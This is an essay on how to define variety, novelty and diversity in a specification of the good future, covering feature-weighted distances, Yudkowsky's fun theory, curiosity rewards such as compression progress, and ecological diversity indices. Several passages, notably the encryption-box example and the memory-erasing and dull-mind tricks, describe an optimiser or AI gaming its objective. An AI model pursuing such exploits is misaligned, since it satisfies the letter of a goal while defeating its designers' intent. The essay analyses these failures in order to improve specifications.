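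A larger problem is that the formula takes the distance as given, so someone has to decide which features count toward it. Suppose an author describes each life by 100 yes-or-no features, of which 60 are things people care about and 40 are details of the wallpaper, and measures distance as the share of features that differ. A gardener and a composer who differ in 12 of the 60 and have the same wallpaper are 0.12 apart. Two gardeners who differ only in the 40 wallpaper details are 0.40 apart, so by this measure changing the wallpaper adds more variety than changing the vocation.

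The graded measure limits the exploit. There are 1.1 trillion possible wallpapers, but by a standard result in coding theory, at most 80 of them can all differ from one another in at least half of the 40 details. Most of the trillion gardeners would therefore be close to some other gardener. However, if the author's method counted every new detail as another feature, the optimiser could make the wallpaper more elaborate until it took up most of the description.

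Giving the wallpaper a weight of zero solves the problem for wallpaper, but the author then has to do the same for every other irrelevant feature, including those nobody has thought of. It seems safer to list the features that matter and ignore everything else, although this risks leaving out something valuable.

### Which features should count

Forethought suggests comparing experiences by the quality of the feeling (such as joy, awe, affection or cosiness), their complexity, the senses involved, what they are about, and perhaps their duration and how all of these change over time. Each feature rules out some trivial variations but allows others.

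Differences in feeling are the hardest of these to fake. Awe and cosiness differ in a way that most people care about, and superficial changes can't turn one into the other. But if only feeling counted, the joy of proving a theorem and the joy of surfing might be the same type, and an optimiser could satisfy the requirement with a few dozen varieties of hedonium, one for each feeling.

The content of an experience, meaning what it is about, separates the theorem from the surfing, but it also separates a house numbered 4,711 from one numbered 4,712, and a round sun from a cubic one. Most labels that a mind can notice are part of the content, so an author who includes content has to decide which differences within it are large. A good measure should put two versions of a video game close together if they differ only by a few pixels that a player would hardly notice, and should treat falling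 in love with a different person as a larger difference.

Complexity can distinguish a chord from a symphony, but two very different symphonies may be equally complex. An optimiser could also make an experience more complex by adding noise. Duration and shape over time capture some real differences, since an hour that builds towards a triumph is unlike an hour that begins with one. But both are very easy to adjust, and a mind that enjoys the same sunset for 10, 11 and then 12 minutes has had little variety.

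An author can limit the damage by giving each feature a weight and adding up the weighted differences. Suppose feeling has a weight of 0.5, content 0.4 and duration 0.1, and each difference runs from 0 to 1. Two experiences that differ only in duration can then be at most 0.1 apart, however much the optimiser varies it. The weight therefore limits how much the author loses by being wrong about that feature. An author should probably give low weights to features that are easy for the optimiser to vary, even if they are fairly important.

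Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, an essay critical of the Saturation View, points out that the view's map of possible experiences fixes how much space each type takes up and how much value it can contribute, as well as the distances between experiences. These sizes affect the outcome as much as the distances do. If sights occupied nine-tenths of the map and sounds one-tenth, with equal value available at every point, the optimiser would devote most of its effort to sights. MacAskill thinks that a future full of joyful and highly diverse human-like lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if it left out AI and alien forms of life. That follows if human-like lives occupy a small part of the map, but an author who drew the map differently would reach a different conclusion.

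Forethought's draft offers two ways to justify such choices. One is to treat types and distances as value judgements from the start, so that a shade of paint counts for little simply because people, on reflection, don't think it matters. This suits an author who wants to prevent trivial variation. But a measure adjusted to give the right answers can't then be evidence that they are right. One reader of the draft objects on these grounds to its assumption that barely good lives cover only a small part of the map. The assumption looks ad hoc to him, since barely good lives might well be more diverse than excellent ones.

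The other approach is to use a notion of similarity that doesn't depend on anyone's values. Forethought argues, for example, that riding a bicycle can be barely enjoyable but creative insight cannot, so some kinds of experience exist only at high levels of welfare. People could check a claim like this without agreeing about ethics. But an independent notion may count differences that the author wanted to ignore, since a repainted wall is different by most physical measures. In practice, someone will probably have to make value judgements to choose the features, and the author can then use independent measurements to compare experiences on each one.

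### Why the level of welfare is left out

Forethought excludes only one feature outright from an experience's type, which is its welfare level, or how good it is. If welfare were part of the type, the same life at levels 7, 8 and 9 would count as three types, and an optimiser could create variety by making some people worse off. Excluding welfare also lets the draft keep its restricted form of Pareto. If raising the gardener's welfare changed her type, it might make her more similar to other people and reduce variety.

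A reader named Vitalik worried that the view would still favour inequality. In a world of a billion people with equal and fairly good lives, it might favour giving any extra resources to one person, because that world has no tycoons yet. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but only if the money makes the tycoon's life different in kind. When variety is held fixed, inequality is neutral or bad on this view.

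Separating the kind of feeling from its amount can be hard, because ecstasy differs from contentment in both. One option is to describe a feeling by the proportions of its components. An experience with 6 units of joy and 2 of awe is three-quarters joy, and still is if both amounts double. This would treat mild and overwhelming joy as the same type, which some people will find wrong.

Forethought's draft doesn't entirely exclude welfare from what defines an experience's type. Its simplified example has nine types, one of which is reserved for experiences with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01. The draft also argues that barely good experiences are less varied because their welfare levels fall within a narrow range. But that range could contain any number of types if welfare isn't part of an experience's type. The argument about bicycles and insight doesn't have this problem.

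### Differences that nobody experiences

The easiest label to add is one that no mind notices, such as a serial number in memory that the program never reads. Two machines with different serial numbers are in different states, so a rule that compares complete computations treats them as distinct. If variety matters because a world should cover as much as possible of the range of good experiences, as MacAskill proposes in the Forethought draft, different serial numbers should not count as variety.

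This is harder to maintain for people who think welfare depends on more than experience. Suppose one composer spends ten years on a symphony, and a second begins life today with false memories of having done so. Their experiences could be identical this afternoon, but only the first has achieved anything. Someone who values achievement may want to count the two as different types. They could count only differences that affect welfare on their own theory, which would include the composer's ten years of work and exclude the serial number.

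Whichever rule the author chooses, an optimiser can inspect only physical states and computations. To ignore differences that nobody experiences, it needs a theory of which computations produce which experiences, and Bostrom's copper computer shows how uncertain even the number of minds is under such a theory. An error in either direction would be serious. If the theory treats a different unread serial number as a different experience, the optimiser can tile copies that differ only in that number. If the theory leaves out some part of experience, the optimiser has no reason to vary that part.

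## Defining novelty by what a mind can still learn

An author can define an activity as novel for someone if it teaches them something they didn't already know, rather than by comparing it with other experiences. Another shade of wall paint then adds almost no novelty, because it teaches nothing beyond its own colour. The same lesson can also be new to a child but not to her teacher, a difference that a measure of distance between lessons wouldn't capture.

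### The 162,329th table leg

The proposal belongs to "fun theory", a series of essays in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, asks what would make a very long future worth living. *Complex Novelty*, one of the essays, opens with a scene from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a digital person, has software that gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has studied the brain for sixty-seven years, written over three hundred comic operas and proved new results in group theory. Now he makes table legs. He has finished 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

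Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. Peer learned nothing from the latest leg that he hadn't already learned from the 162,328 before it. But he is enjoying himself, so nothing is wrong with his life under a specification that counts only enjoyment.

The essay uses the Rubik's Cube to show how learning uses up novelty. Someone who solves a Cube without help discovers that a fixed sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. A second scrambled Cube can still be hard, but the solver can't learn those lessons again, and even a 4×4×4 Cube offers little that is new and as fundamental. Fast learners therefore exhaust a subject sooner, but they also gain access to more subjects. For example, solving the Cube makes group theory easier to invent, whereas a chimpanzee probably can't learn any of this from a Cube.

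Nobody knows whether there is always more to learn. Yudkowsky's evidence that there is comes from the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find the longest time a program of a given size can run and still eventually stop. For one standard model of a computer, the answers for the five smallest sizes are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. No single method gives the answer for every size, so larger sizes may keep requiring new ideas. He considers this suggestive but not conclusive.

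The supply of things to learn also includes many worthless lessons. Anyone who didn't already know that 845 times 109 is 92,105 has just learned something. An optimiser could have a mind multiply ever larger numbers without ever repeating a fact. One commenter on the essay can't see how solving another irrelevant mathematical problem is any better than carving another table leg. A usable definition therefore has to measure how much an activity teaches, and preferably also whether the lesson is worth learning.

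### The level at which repetition should bore

Many kinds of repetition don't bother people. They keep breathing, their cells keep dividing, and the laws of physics stay the same. Fun theory places these at the lowest level, where there are so few ways to do a thing that repetition is unavoidable, and where the repetition supports activities that do vary. At the highest level are activities such as thinking and changing one's mind in response to evidence. Nobody should get so bored with evidence that they start believing things without it.

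Repetition should bore people at intermediate levels, where they choose what to read, play or work on. Playing the same stage of a video game forever is boring, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time.

Whether an experience counts as repetition depends heavily on the level at which it is described. Suppose a conscious chess program is never bored, because every game goes differently. It then gains access to its own code and watches the same routine for rating positions run millions of times. Every game it has ever played was a repetition at the level of the code, but none was at the level of exact timings. Only the level of strategy, which lies between these two, gives an answer that most chess players would accept.

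A simpler rule would be that nothing is boring if it serves only as a means to something else. This would exempt breathing and the mechanics of thought without referring to levels, but it would also exempt Peer's carving, because he wants to reach 200,000 table legs and needs each one to get there.

It is tempting to think that any intelligent agent would have some form of boredom, because every agent has to divide its time between exploiting the best option it knows and exploring for a better one. This trade-off produces something quite different from human boredom. Suppose an agent knows an activity worth 10 points a day. Trying an unfamiliar one earns nothing that day, but has a 10% chance of revealing an activity worth 12. If R days remain after the trial, the expected gain from it is

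0.1 × 2 × R − 10,

which is positive only when R is more than 50. With a million days ahead and 200 activities to try, the agent might explore for 200 days and then repeat the winner for the other 999,800. Exploration takes up 0.02% of its time, and the agent can skip even that if it can work out the best activity by reasoning. Evolution may have given people boredom because it made their ancestors explore, but people now want new experiences for their own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control.

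### People who like repetition

Plenty of people seem happy to do the same things year after year. They keep the same job because it pays well, go bowling every Thursday and play *Mario Kart* thousands of times. When they do want something new, such as a car or a promotion, they often want it for the status and have no interest in learning anything. A machine that forced elaborate new games on them would waste resources and annoy them.

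One reply is that these lives vary more than they seem to. The *Mario Kart* player notices finer details than a newcomer would and usually plays against friends, and other people can always surprise us. This is plausible for *Mario Kart*, but some defenders also apply it to watching the same film over and over, arguing that the viewer always notices something new. "Novelty" in that sense covers almost anything a person might enjoy.

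The definition also undervalues pleasures that recover after a break. Strawberries eaten every six months can stay about as enjoyable as before, but they would score zero on a measure of learning because they no longer teach anyone anything. Another commenter on the essay asks whether Yudkowsky wouldn't carve at least four legs, to have a table, and pleads for some respect for the plain pleasure of doing things.

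These cases are good reasons to make novelty only one term in a specification. If an activity had to teach something to count, the bowlers would have to give up bowling on Thursdays. If learning only adds value, they can keep bowling, although an optimiser that decides who will exist may instead create people who would rather be learning.

### Rewarding surprise

To include learning in a formula, an author needs a number for it. The author could start by counting how often a learner has met something and rewarding whatever is rare. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) note in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that when there are more possible things than a learner could ever meet, the result depends entirely on how someone groups them. The author then again has to decide where to draw the borders between classes.

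*Prediction error* measures novelty without counting. The learner keeps a model that forecasts its next observation, and it is rewarded when the forecast is wrong. The reward is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to what it observed. This is 0 bits for an event the model predicted with certainty, 1 for a fair coin toss, and about 10 for an event with a probability of one in a thousand. Familiar things become predictable, so they give less reward and the learner moves on to others.

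However, the learner never loses interest in noise. A fair coin toss earns it 1 bit every time, because no amount of study makes the toss predictable. Random static on a screen with a million black or white pixels earns it a million bits per frame. An agent that seeks prediction errors will therefore keep watching the static, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues tried this with a simulated television. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, they trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 games and simulated environments, and many of the agents played surprisingly well. Losing a life often sends a player back to a familiar opening screen, which is easy to predict and so earns little reward. They also built a maze with a goal in it. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents also rewarded for prediction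 errors learned to reach it every time. Then the researchers added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

An earlier remedy was to make agents predict only the features of the world that their own actions affect, which rules out ordinary static. It fails in that experiment because the agent has a remote control, and changing the channel affects the noise.

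Another remedy is to train several models on the same experience and reward the agent when their predictions disagree. If the agent watches static, the models all eventually learn to make the same even-odds forecast, so their disagreement fades even though their error remains. Burda and others proposed a different method later in 2018, called random network distillation. The agent tries to predict how a second neural network, whose connections are random but never change, will respond to what the agent is seeing. Since the right answer doesn't depend on chance, an error mostly means that the agent has seen little like this before. On the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is hard to explore, this method averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. But a screen that kept showing unfamiliar kinds of picture would still hold the agent's attention, even if the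 pictures weren't worth seeing.

### Rewarding improvement

A more thorough solution is to reward improvement instead of error. *Learning progress* is the learner's error on a task before an experience minus its error on that task afterwards. The error on static is the same before and after, so watching static produces no reward.

But the learner can still earn rewards by memorising junk. If it memorises a page of a million random bits, its error on that page falls from a million bits to zero, and it can repeat this with new pages indefinitely. How bad this is depends on the task that defines the error, which whoever writes the specification has to choose.

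*Compression progress* deals with memorised junk by charging the learner for what it stores. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since around 1990, defines it through the length of a description. Let L be the number of bits needed to write down the learner's model of the world, plus the number needed to reconstruct everything it has observed with the model's help. Then

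compression progress = old L − new L,

with both lengths measured on the same observations. The learner shortens L by finding a regularity that replaces many separate facts. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) gives Newton's law of gravity as an example. A short piece of code greatly reduces the bits needed to record falling apples and many other objects, and Einstein's theory later shortened the record further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions.

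Some invented numbers show how the measures differ. Suppose 1,000 falling apples take 30,000 bits to record. Newton's law takes 500 bits to state and leaves 5 bits of unexplained detail per apple, or 5,000 in all, so L falls from 30,000 to 5,500 bits.

| What the learner observes | Prediction error at first | Learning progress | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frame of static, 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
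| A page of 1,000,000 random bits, learned by heart | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The first 1,000 apples | 30,000 | 25,000 | 24,500 |
| The next 1,000 apples | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Only compression progress ranks the first apples above both kinds of noise. It also correctly counts the game level with altered pixels as not novel. Each new colour adds a few bits to the record and explains nothing, so L never falls. Serial numbers and other irrelevant labels don't count as novel for the same reason. This is an advantage over the measures of similarity in the previous section, because nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance.

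### The encryption box

In 2009, Schmidhuber spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he cared about the change in the number of bits saved, not the number itself. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, a page on the difficulties of AI alignment, he proposed gains in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI, and he expected an AI with this goal to do science and make beautiful art. In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested something else the AI might do.

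The AI could build a box that works as follows:

1. The box takes a completely regular string, such as a billion 1s in a row.
2. It picks a random key of 256 bits, encrypts the string with it and shows the AI the result. Without the key, a well-encrypted string looks like noise, so the AI has to record it in full. This adds a billion bits to L.
3. The box reveals the key. The AI can now replace the whole record with "a billion 1s, encrypted with this key". Once it knows the cipher, that takes 256 bits for the key and a few dozen more for the rest.
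4. The box picks a new key and starts again.

Each round gives the AI about 999,999,700 bits of compression progress, roughly 40,000 times as much as it got from Newton's law and a thousand apples. A computer that encrypts a gigabyte per second can prepare a round in an eighth of a second. By this measure the AI is making discoveries very quickly, but each time it learns only that the string was all 1s.

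The reason becomes clearer from adding up the progress over a learner's whole life. If the learner starts with nothing and keeps all its observations,

total progress = bits needed to record each observation when it first arrives − length of the final description.

An optimiser will therefore seek observations that look as complicated as possible at first and turn out to be as simple as possible. Scientists find some of these in nature, and cryptographers have spent decades designing systems that produce them on demand.

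The AI really has shortened its description, exactly as the definition requires, so this isn't a case of tampering with its own reward signal, which is a danger for almost any goal. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) credits Rayhawk with the general lesson that not everything interesting by this definition is interesting to humans. No one would enjoy a pace of a billion bits every eighth of a second. Looks adds that people also like rewards spaced out so that they aren't satisfied too soon, and that this often outweighs any wish for faster compression.

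As one repair, the author could count only progress that the learner makes by its own effort, so that being shown the key does not count. But the box could then use a key with only 40 unknown bits and let the learner find them. A machine that tries a billion possibilities per second can test all of them, about 1.1 trillion, in some 18 minutes. This progress would count because the learner made it by its own effort, even though each round repeats the same work.

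Banning puzzles that the AI built itself would exclude the box, but it would also exclude a detective novel that the AI wrote for its own amusement. A name in the novel's last chapter makes sense of two hundred pages of odd details, which is roughly what the key does. The ban is also easy to evade if a second machine can build the boxes. *Unforeseen maximum* warns that when an author penalises one bad option, the next-best option is often similar and still bad.

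The most promising fix is to require that a discovery also shorten descriptions of other things. Newton's law applies to moons as well as apples, whereas a key is useless for the next string. But the optimiser can adapt the box to this requirement by encrypting a thousand strings with one key and distributing them around the galaxy. The key learned from the first string then shortens the descriptions of the other 999. To prevent this, the author would have to specify which observations matter, such as those from parts of nature that the optimiser hasn't arranged. That might work for a while, but there will be fewer such observations as the optimiser rearranges more of nature.

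### Expected future progress

In a 2026 paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber propose a new definition, in which something is interesting to the extent that the learner can expect future compression progress from it. Earlier measures capture progress after the learner has made the effort, which doesn't help a system decide what to study next. *Position*, a set of slides by Schmidhuber and Herrmann on the same idea, adds "under further engagement" to the definition.

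The paper's main result concerns when past progress predicts more of it. Imagine a learner that checks possible explanations of some data in order of complexity. The last explanation that shortened its description took 40 bits to state, and it has since checked everything up to 50 bits without success. The paper calls the difference of 10 the *stagnation length*. Leaving aside a correction that depends on the length of the data, the chance of any further breakthrough is about

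2^(−stagnation length),

or 1 in 1,024 here. If the learner reaches 60 bits with nothing to show for it, the chance is about one in a million. How recent the last breakthrough was matters far more than how large it was or how many came before it.

The exact odds of a breakthrough depend on how the learner assumes its data were produced. It might assume that the data resemble random typing, or that a randomly typed program produced them, which makes hidden order more common. Suppose the learner's best description is 150 bits long and it has checked explanations up to 50 bits. A breakthrough is then about 99 times as likely under the program assumption as under the random-typing assumption, and the expected progress is about 2,475 times as great. If the learner instead assumes that quick computations produced the data, it should expect almost no further progress.

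These results apply to running times that no physical computer could reach, so the authors also ran experiments on three simple systems that can in principle compute anything a computer can. In each system, they ran every program up to a fixed length, stopping each program after at most 100,000 steps. There were about 120 million programs in one system, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the third. In all three, the remaining progress shrank as the time since the last breakthrough grew.

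The new definition handles some cases of the encryption box correctly. A string whose key the learner already has is boring because nothing is left to find. A locked string on its own is also boring, because the learner could work on it for the lifetime of the universe without success, and the stagnation length would keep growing.

But the learner can also engage with the box itself. After a thousand rounds, any competent forecaster would expect another billion bits from the next one. The last breakthrough is never more than a round old, so judging by recency also favours the box. The authors suspect that in structured domains a long history of steady progress should count for more than it does in their theory, which would favour the box further because it has made progress in every round. They answer the worry that their measure ignores content by saying that a mature system can build its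 knowledge of content into its assumptions about what to expect. But the correct expectation for the box is very high, so knowing more about it makes it more attractive.

Replacing actual progress with expected progress therefore removes the reward for individual strings but not the reward for building boxes. Herrmann and Schmidhuber aim to give self-improving systems a way to choose what to learn from, not to measure what makes the future good. But their systems would generate their own material to study, so the box is a practical problem for them too.

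### Changing the learner instead of the world

All these measures depend on the state of the learner, and changing the learner may be easier for an optimiser than finding something new. The crudest method is to erase memories. A learner that forgets Newton's law can rediscover it repeatedly and gain another 24,500 bits each time. Deleting the apples themselves would also shorten the description, without any understanding.

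Schmidhuber's original scheme, in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), blocks the second trick by having agents store every observation they make and treating the data as "holy". An author can block the first trick by subtracting whatever forgetting adds to the description. Losing Newton's law then subtracts 24,500 bits and finding it again adds 24,500, so the agent gains nothing from the cycle.

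Neither rule prevents an optimiser from creating new minds. If a billion minds each watch a thousand apples and discover gravity, they make 24.5 trillion bits of progress in total without forgetting anything. An author might welcome this, since most people think it is good for children to learn things that adults already know. But once a mind has learned the most rewarding lessons, it adds less to the total than a new mind would. If ending a life carries no penalty, the optimiser will replace each mind at that point and fill the universe with beginners who all learn the same lessons.

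*Complex Novelty* mentions a subtler method, as a joke. Peer could make himself stupid enough for table legs to be difficult again, and so bad at generalising that each one would be a new and exciting challenge. Suppose a leg takes 10,000 bits to record, and noticing how the grain runs cuts that to 9,000. An ordinary carver notices this once, gains 1,000 bits and records all later legs in 9,000. A carver who can't apply the lesson to the next leg keeps all his memories but makes the same discovery every time, so after 162,329 legs he has gained about 162 million bits.

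Yudkowsky argues that cleverer minds have far more to discover, because the number of problems they can understand grows much faster than the time they need to exhaust them. That is a good reason for a person to want a better mind. An optimiser, however, compares progress per unit of resource, so it could still favour dull minds if they need very few resources to run.

The author could stop all of these tricks by measuring novelty against a fixed reference learner that remembers everything any mind has ever observed and generalises well. Relearning gravity and the second table leg would then get no credit. But children would also get no credit for learning to read, and the discoveries that did get credit might mean nothing to the minds that made them.

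The author would also have to decide how much computing power the reference learner has. With unlimited power, it can try every possible key, so the encrypted strings never look complicated to it and the box earns almost nothing. But it can also derive every provable theorem from the axioms, so no proof would count as new. A learner with limited power can find a proof surprising, but it can also find the box's encrypted strings surprising.

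## Adding a diversity score to total value

A diversity score is the D in the formula w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ + D, which can't be used until someone defines D. Unlike a measure of novelty, the score doesn't depend on what any learner already knows.

Ecologists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about how to define a diversity score for places such as forests and ponds. Their formulas use a list of types and each type's share of the population, so they work as well for lives or experiences as for species.

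### Counting types

The simplest score is the number of types present, regardless of how common each type is. A world of a million lives, in which 999,991 are copies of one sailor and the other nine are all different, has 10 types. It gets the same score as a world with 100,000 lives of each type. An optimiser can therefore make one specimen of every other type and use the remaining resources to copy the pattern that otherwise scores highest. The share taken up by these single specimens shrinks as the world grows. In a population of a trillion, nine lives are about a billionth of one percent.

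Hill (1973), in *Diversity and Evenness*, showed that the number of types and two other common measures belong to one continuous family, whose members differ only in how far they include or ignore rare species. If the shares of the types are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_S, the *Hill number* of order q is

D = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + p_S^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

With q = 0, every nonzero share counts as 1, so the formula gives the number of types. With q = 2, it becomes 1/(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_S²). The sum in the denominator is the chance that two individuals drawn at random belong to the same type. For the sailor and her nine companions that chance is 0.999982, so the score is about 1.00002, barely above a perfect monoculture's score of 1.

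Hill numbers are *effective numbers*, meaning that a population of 16 equally common types scores 16 at every order. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that ecologists have often gone wrong by using other indices as if they had this property. One popular index is 1 minus the chance that two random individuals are of the same type. A world with 100 equally common types scores 0.99 on this index and a world with 10 scores 0.90, so an optimiser that wiped out nine-tenths of the types would lose only about 9% of its score, whereas the Hill number would fall by 90%.

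Other formulas are possible, but *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists some conditions that ecologists want any diversity measure to meet, such as giving a score of N to N equally common and completely different species. In *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), the mathematician Tom Leinster proves that Hill numbers are the only reasonable measures based solely on each species' share of the total. An author who accepts these conditions and wants to use only shares just has to choose the order of the Hill number.

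### Choosing the order

Different orders can rank the same two populations differently. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) compares a bird community in which one species dominates three rare ones with a community of three equally common species. The first is more diverse at order 0 because it has more species. At very high orders, only the most common species matters, so the second is more diverse.

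They also prove that a single mix of types maximises diversity at every order. The choice of order would therefore hardly matter for an optimiser that pursued only diversity. Order 0 is a partial exception, because other mixes can also maximise it. But an optimiser that also pursues welfare will stop short of the most diverse mix, and the order then determines how much monoculture the score allows.

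Suppose half of all lives are copies of pattern A, and the other half is divided equally among a million other types. The formula above is undefined at order 1, so ecologists use its limiting value, which gives this world a score of 2,000. At order 2 it scores just under 4, and it could not score above 4 however the other half were divided. At infinite order the score is 1 divided by the largest share, so this world scores 2, as it would if the other half were all copies of a single pattern B.

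Order 2 seems a reasonable compromise, since it penalises a dominant type heavily but still gives the world with a million other types twice the score of the world with only A and B. However, very rare types count for almost nothing, so the score doesn't reflect the view that a single unique life in a galaxy of copies is precious.

### Types that are nearly the same

Hill numbers treat any two types as having nothing in common, so they depend on how someone sorts the population. Jost notes that if an ecologist counts the males and females of every species as separate species, the Hill number doubles, whatever each species' share was. He considers this a virtue, because twice as many groups should mean twice the diversity. But worthless labels can also raise the score, and 20 yes-or-no labels can multiply it by about a million in a large population.

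Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, complain that under the usual measures six species of barnacle are as diverse as six dramatically different species. Their remedy is to add a similarity Z between 0 and 1 for every pair of types. First they calculate how ordinary each type is, meaning how similar it is on average to an individual drawn at random:

oᵢ = p₁·Zᵢ₁ + p₂·Zᵢ₂ + … + p_S·Zᵢ_S.

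Then the diversity of order q is

D = (p₁·o₁^(q − 1) + p₂·o₂^(q − 1) + … + p_S·o_S^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q)).

At order 2 this is 1 divided by the average similarity of two individuals drawn at random. If different types have nothing in common, each oᵢ is just pᵢ and the formula gives the Hill number again. Any overlap between types makes the score lower than the Hill number. (*Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies both formulas to the places in AI-generated images, has this backwards.)

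Take 1,000 equally common types, each with a similarity of 0.999 to every other. They could be one life in 1,000 rooms, each with a slightly different shade of paint. The Hill number is 1,000. But two random individuals have an average similarity of

(1/1,000) × 1 + (999/1,000) × 0.999 = 0.999001,

so the similarity-sensitive score is about 1.001.

This defence depends on the numbers in Z. Leinster and Cobbold let the user decide what "similar" means, and for distances from zero to infinity they suggest the formula Z = e^(−u·d), where d is the distance between two types and u is a constant. Suppose u is 1, and the optimiser gives the 1,000 rooms elaborate wallpaper, with ten details that differ between any two rooms. If each detail adds 1 to the distance, similarity falls to about 0.00005 and the score rises to 957, even though the lives are no more different than when only the paint varied.

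Giving wallpaper a low weight limits the damage here too. If every pair of lives in a population has a similarity of at least s, the diversity score can't exceed 1/s at any order. So if wallpaper can lower similarity by at most 0.1, a population whose lives differ only in wallpaper can score at most 1.11, however many lives it contains. To set the weights, the author still has to know which features are worthless.

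The same limit applies to differences that do matter. If any two people are at least half alike because they are both human, humanity's diversity score can never exceed 2. The similarity values therefore determine how much diversity can be gained, as well as which populations have more of it, and this matters once the score is weighed against welfare.

### Raising the score by removing types

A similarity-sensitive score can go down when a new type appears. Leinster and Meckes describe a forest with one species of oak and ten of pine, all equally common, to which someone adds an eleventh pine species. If any two pine species have a similarity of 0.9 and the oak has a similarity of 0 to every pine, the order-2 score drops from 1.315 to 1.297, because pines now make up more of the forest. Conversely, eliminating a species can increase diversity.

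An optimiser that controls the proportions would be less drastic here and make nearly half the trees oaks. The eleventh pine then raises the best possible score, but only from 2.099 to 2.100. In other cases the most diverse mix does leave a type out. Suppose the measure gives an artist who both paints and sculpts a similarity of 1 to a painter and to a sculptor, but gives the painter and the sculptor a similarity of 0 to each other. The most diverse mix is then half painters and half sculptors, with no one who does both.

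Leinster and Meckes think it is reasonable that the most diverse mix can leave out some types. They argue that anyone who objects must value the distinction between those types, and so should have given them a low similarity. They also show that the most diverse mix includes every type if similarity comes from a tree, as when a biologist assigns 0.8 to species in the same genus, 0.5 to those in the same family and 0 to the rest. An author might arrange kinds of life in a tree for that reason, although someone who both paints and sculpts doesn't fit neatly on one branch.

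### Weitzman's measure

The economist Martin Weitzman took distances between types as his only input. In *On Diversity*, Weitzman (1992) builds up the value of a collection one member at a time. A single type has a value of 0 (or any fixed starting amount). For a larger collection S, the rule is

V(S) = the largest value, over all members i, of V(S without i) + (distance from i to its nearest neighbour in the rest of S).

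For a gardener and a composer who are 1.0 apart, the value is 1.0. The measure suits conservation, where losing the last member of a species matters most, and *What to Preserve* (1993) applies the theory to protecting cranes.

It can make a newcomer add more value when there is already more variety, although most people would expect the newcomer to add less. Suppose a florist already exists alongside the gardener, at a distance of 0.4 from the gardener and 1.3 from the composer. The gardener and the florist together have a value of 0.4, and all three have a value of 1.7, so the composer adds 1.3 instead of the 1.0 it would add without the florist.

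A bigger problem for a specification is that the measure ignores how common each type is, so a token sample of each type is enough to satisfy it. It also handles near-duplicates less well than Leinster and Cobbold's measure, because small distances add up without limit. The table compares the measures on three populations. In the first, different types are 1 apart and have a similarity of 0. In the other two, they are 0.001 apart and have a similarity of 0.999.

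| Measure | One copied life and nine token lives | 1,000 near-duplicates | 1,000,000 near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hill number, order 2 | 1.00002 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Leinster and Cobbold, order 2 | 1.00002 | 1.001 | 1.001 |
| Weitzman | 9 | about 1 | about 1,000 |

Weitzman's measure gives a million rooms that differ only in their paint about the same value as a thousand lives with nothing in common. Only Leinster and Cobbold's measure resists both exploits, and it does so only if the similarity values it uses are accurate.

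### Adding the score to welfare

Even a perfect diversity score D has to be combined with welfare. Suppose the value of a world is W + 1,000·D, where W is total welfare. Going from 1 to 10 effective types then adds 9,000 points. But a monoculture with 1% more welfare than the ten-type world scores higher once the ten-type world's W exceeds 900,000, because 1% of 900,000 is 9,000.

A future civilisation could be far larger than that. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, note that our descendants might settle much of the accessible universe, with astronomical numbers of beings. Raising the weight on D from a thousand to a billion only moves the threshold from 900,000 to 900 billion. A higher weight also makes the results in small worlds more absurd. Even at the original weight, a village with a total welfare of 1,000 would score higher by reducing everyone's welfare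 to zero if this gave it three effective types instead of one.

This happens because W grows with the size of the world and D doesn't. Leinster and Meckes stress that diversity depends only on relative numbers, so a well-mixed forest keeps the same diversity if half of it burns down. A fixed weight can therefore balance the two correctly at only one scale.

Addition works better for choices about one item at a time. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) describes Weitzman's rule for deciding which species to save on a limited budget. The rule adds a species' distinctiveness to its other merits, such as the usefulness of goats, and accounts for the cost of saving it. Someone applying the rule never has to weigh one species' distinctiveness against the welfare of a galaxy.

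### Multiplying the two

If the value of a world is W × D, the trade-off between welfare and diversity no longer depends on scale. A monoculture must have ten times the welfare of a world with ten effective types to be equally valuable, whether the worlds contain a thousand lives or a trillion.

This gives variety a very large weight. Ten types of life with an average welfare of 1.1 would score higher than the same number of copies of one life with a welfare of 10. The author can reduce the weight by raising D to a power, making the value W × D^a. With a = 0.1, a monoculture needs only 26% more welfare to match ten effective types. In the 100-pattern example, where A yields 2.00 per unit and the rest yield 1.00, an even mixture outscores A alone if a is more than about 0.15. An author who doesn't know how far ahead the best pattern will be can't be sure that any particular exponent is large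 enough to favor a mixture.

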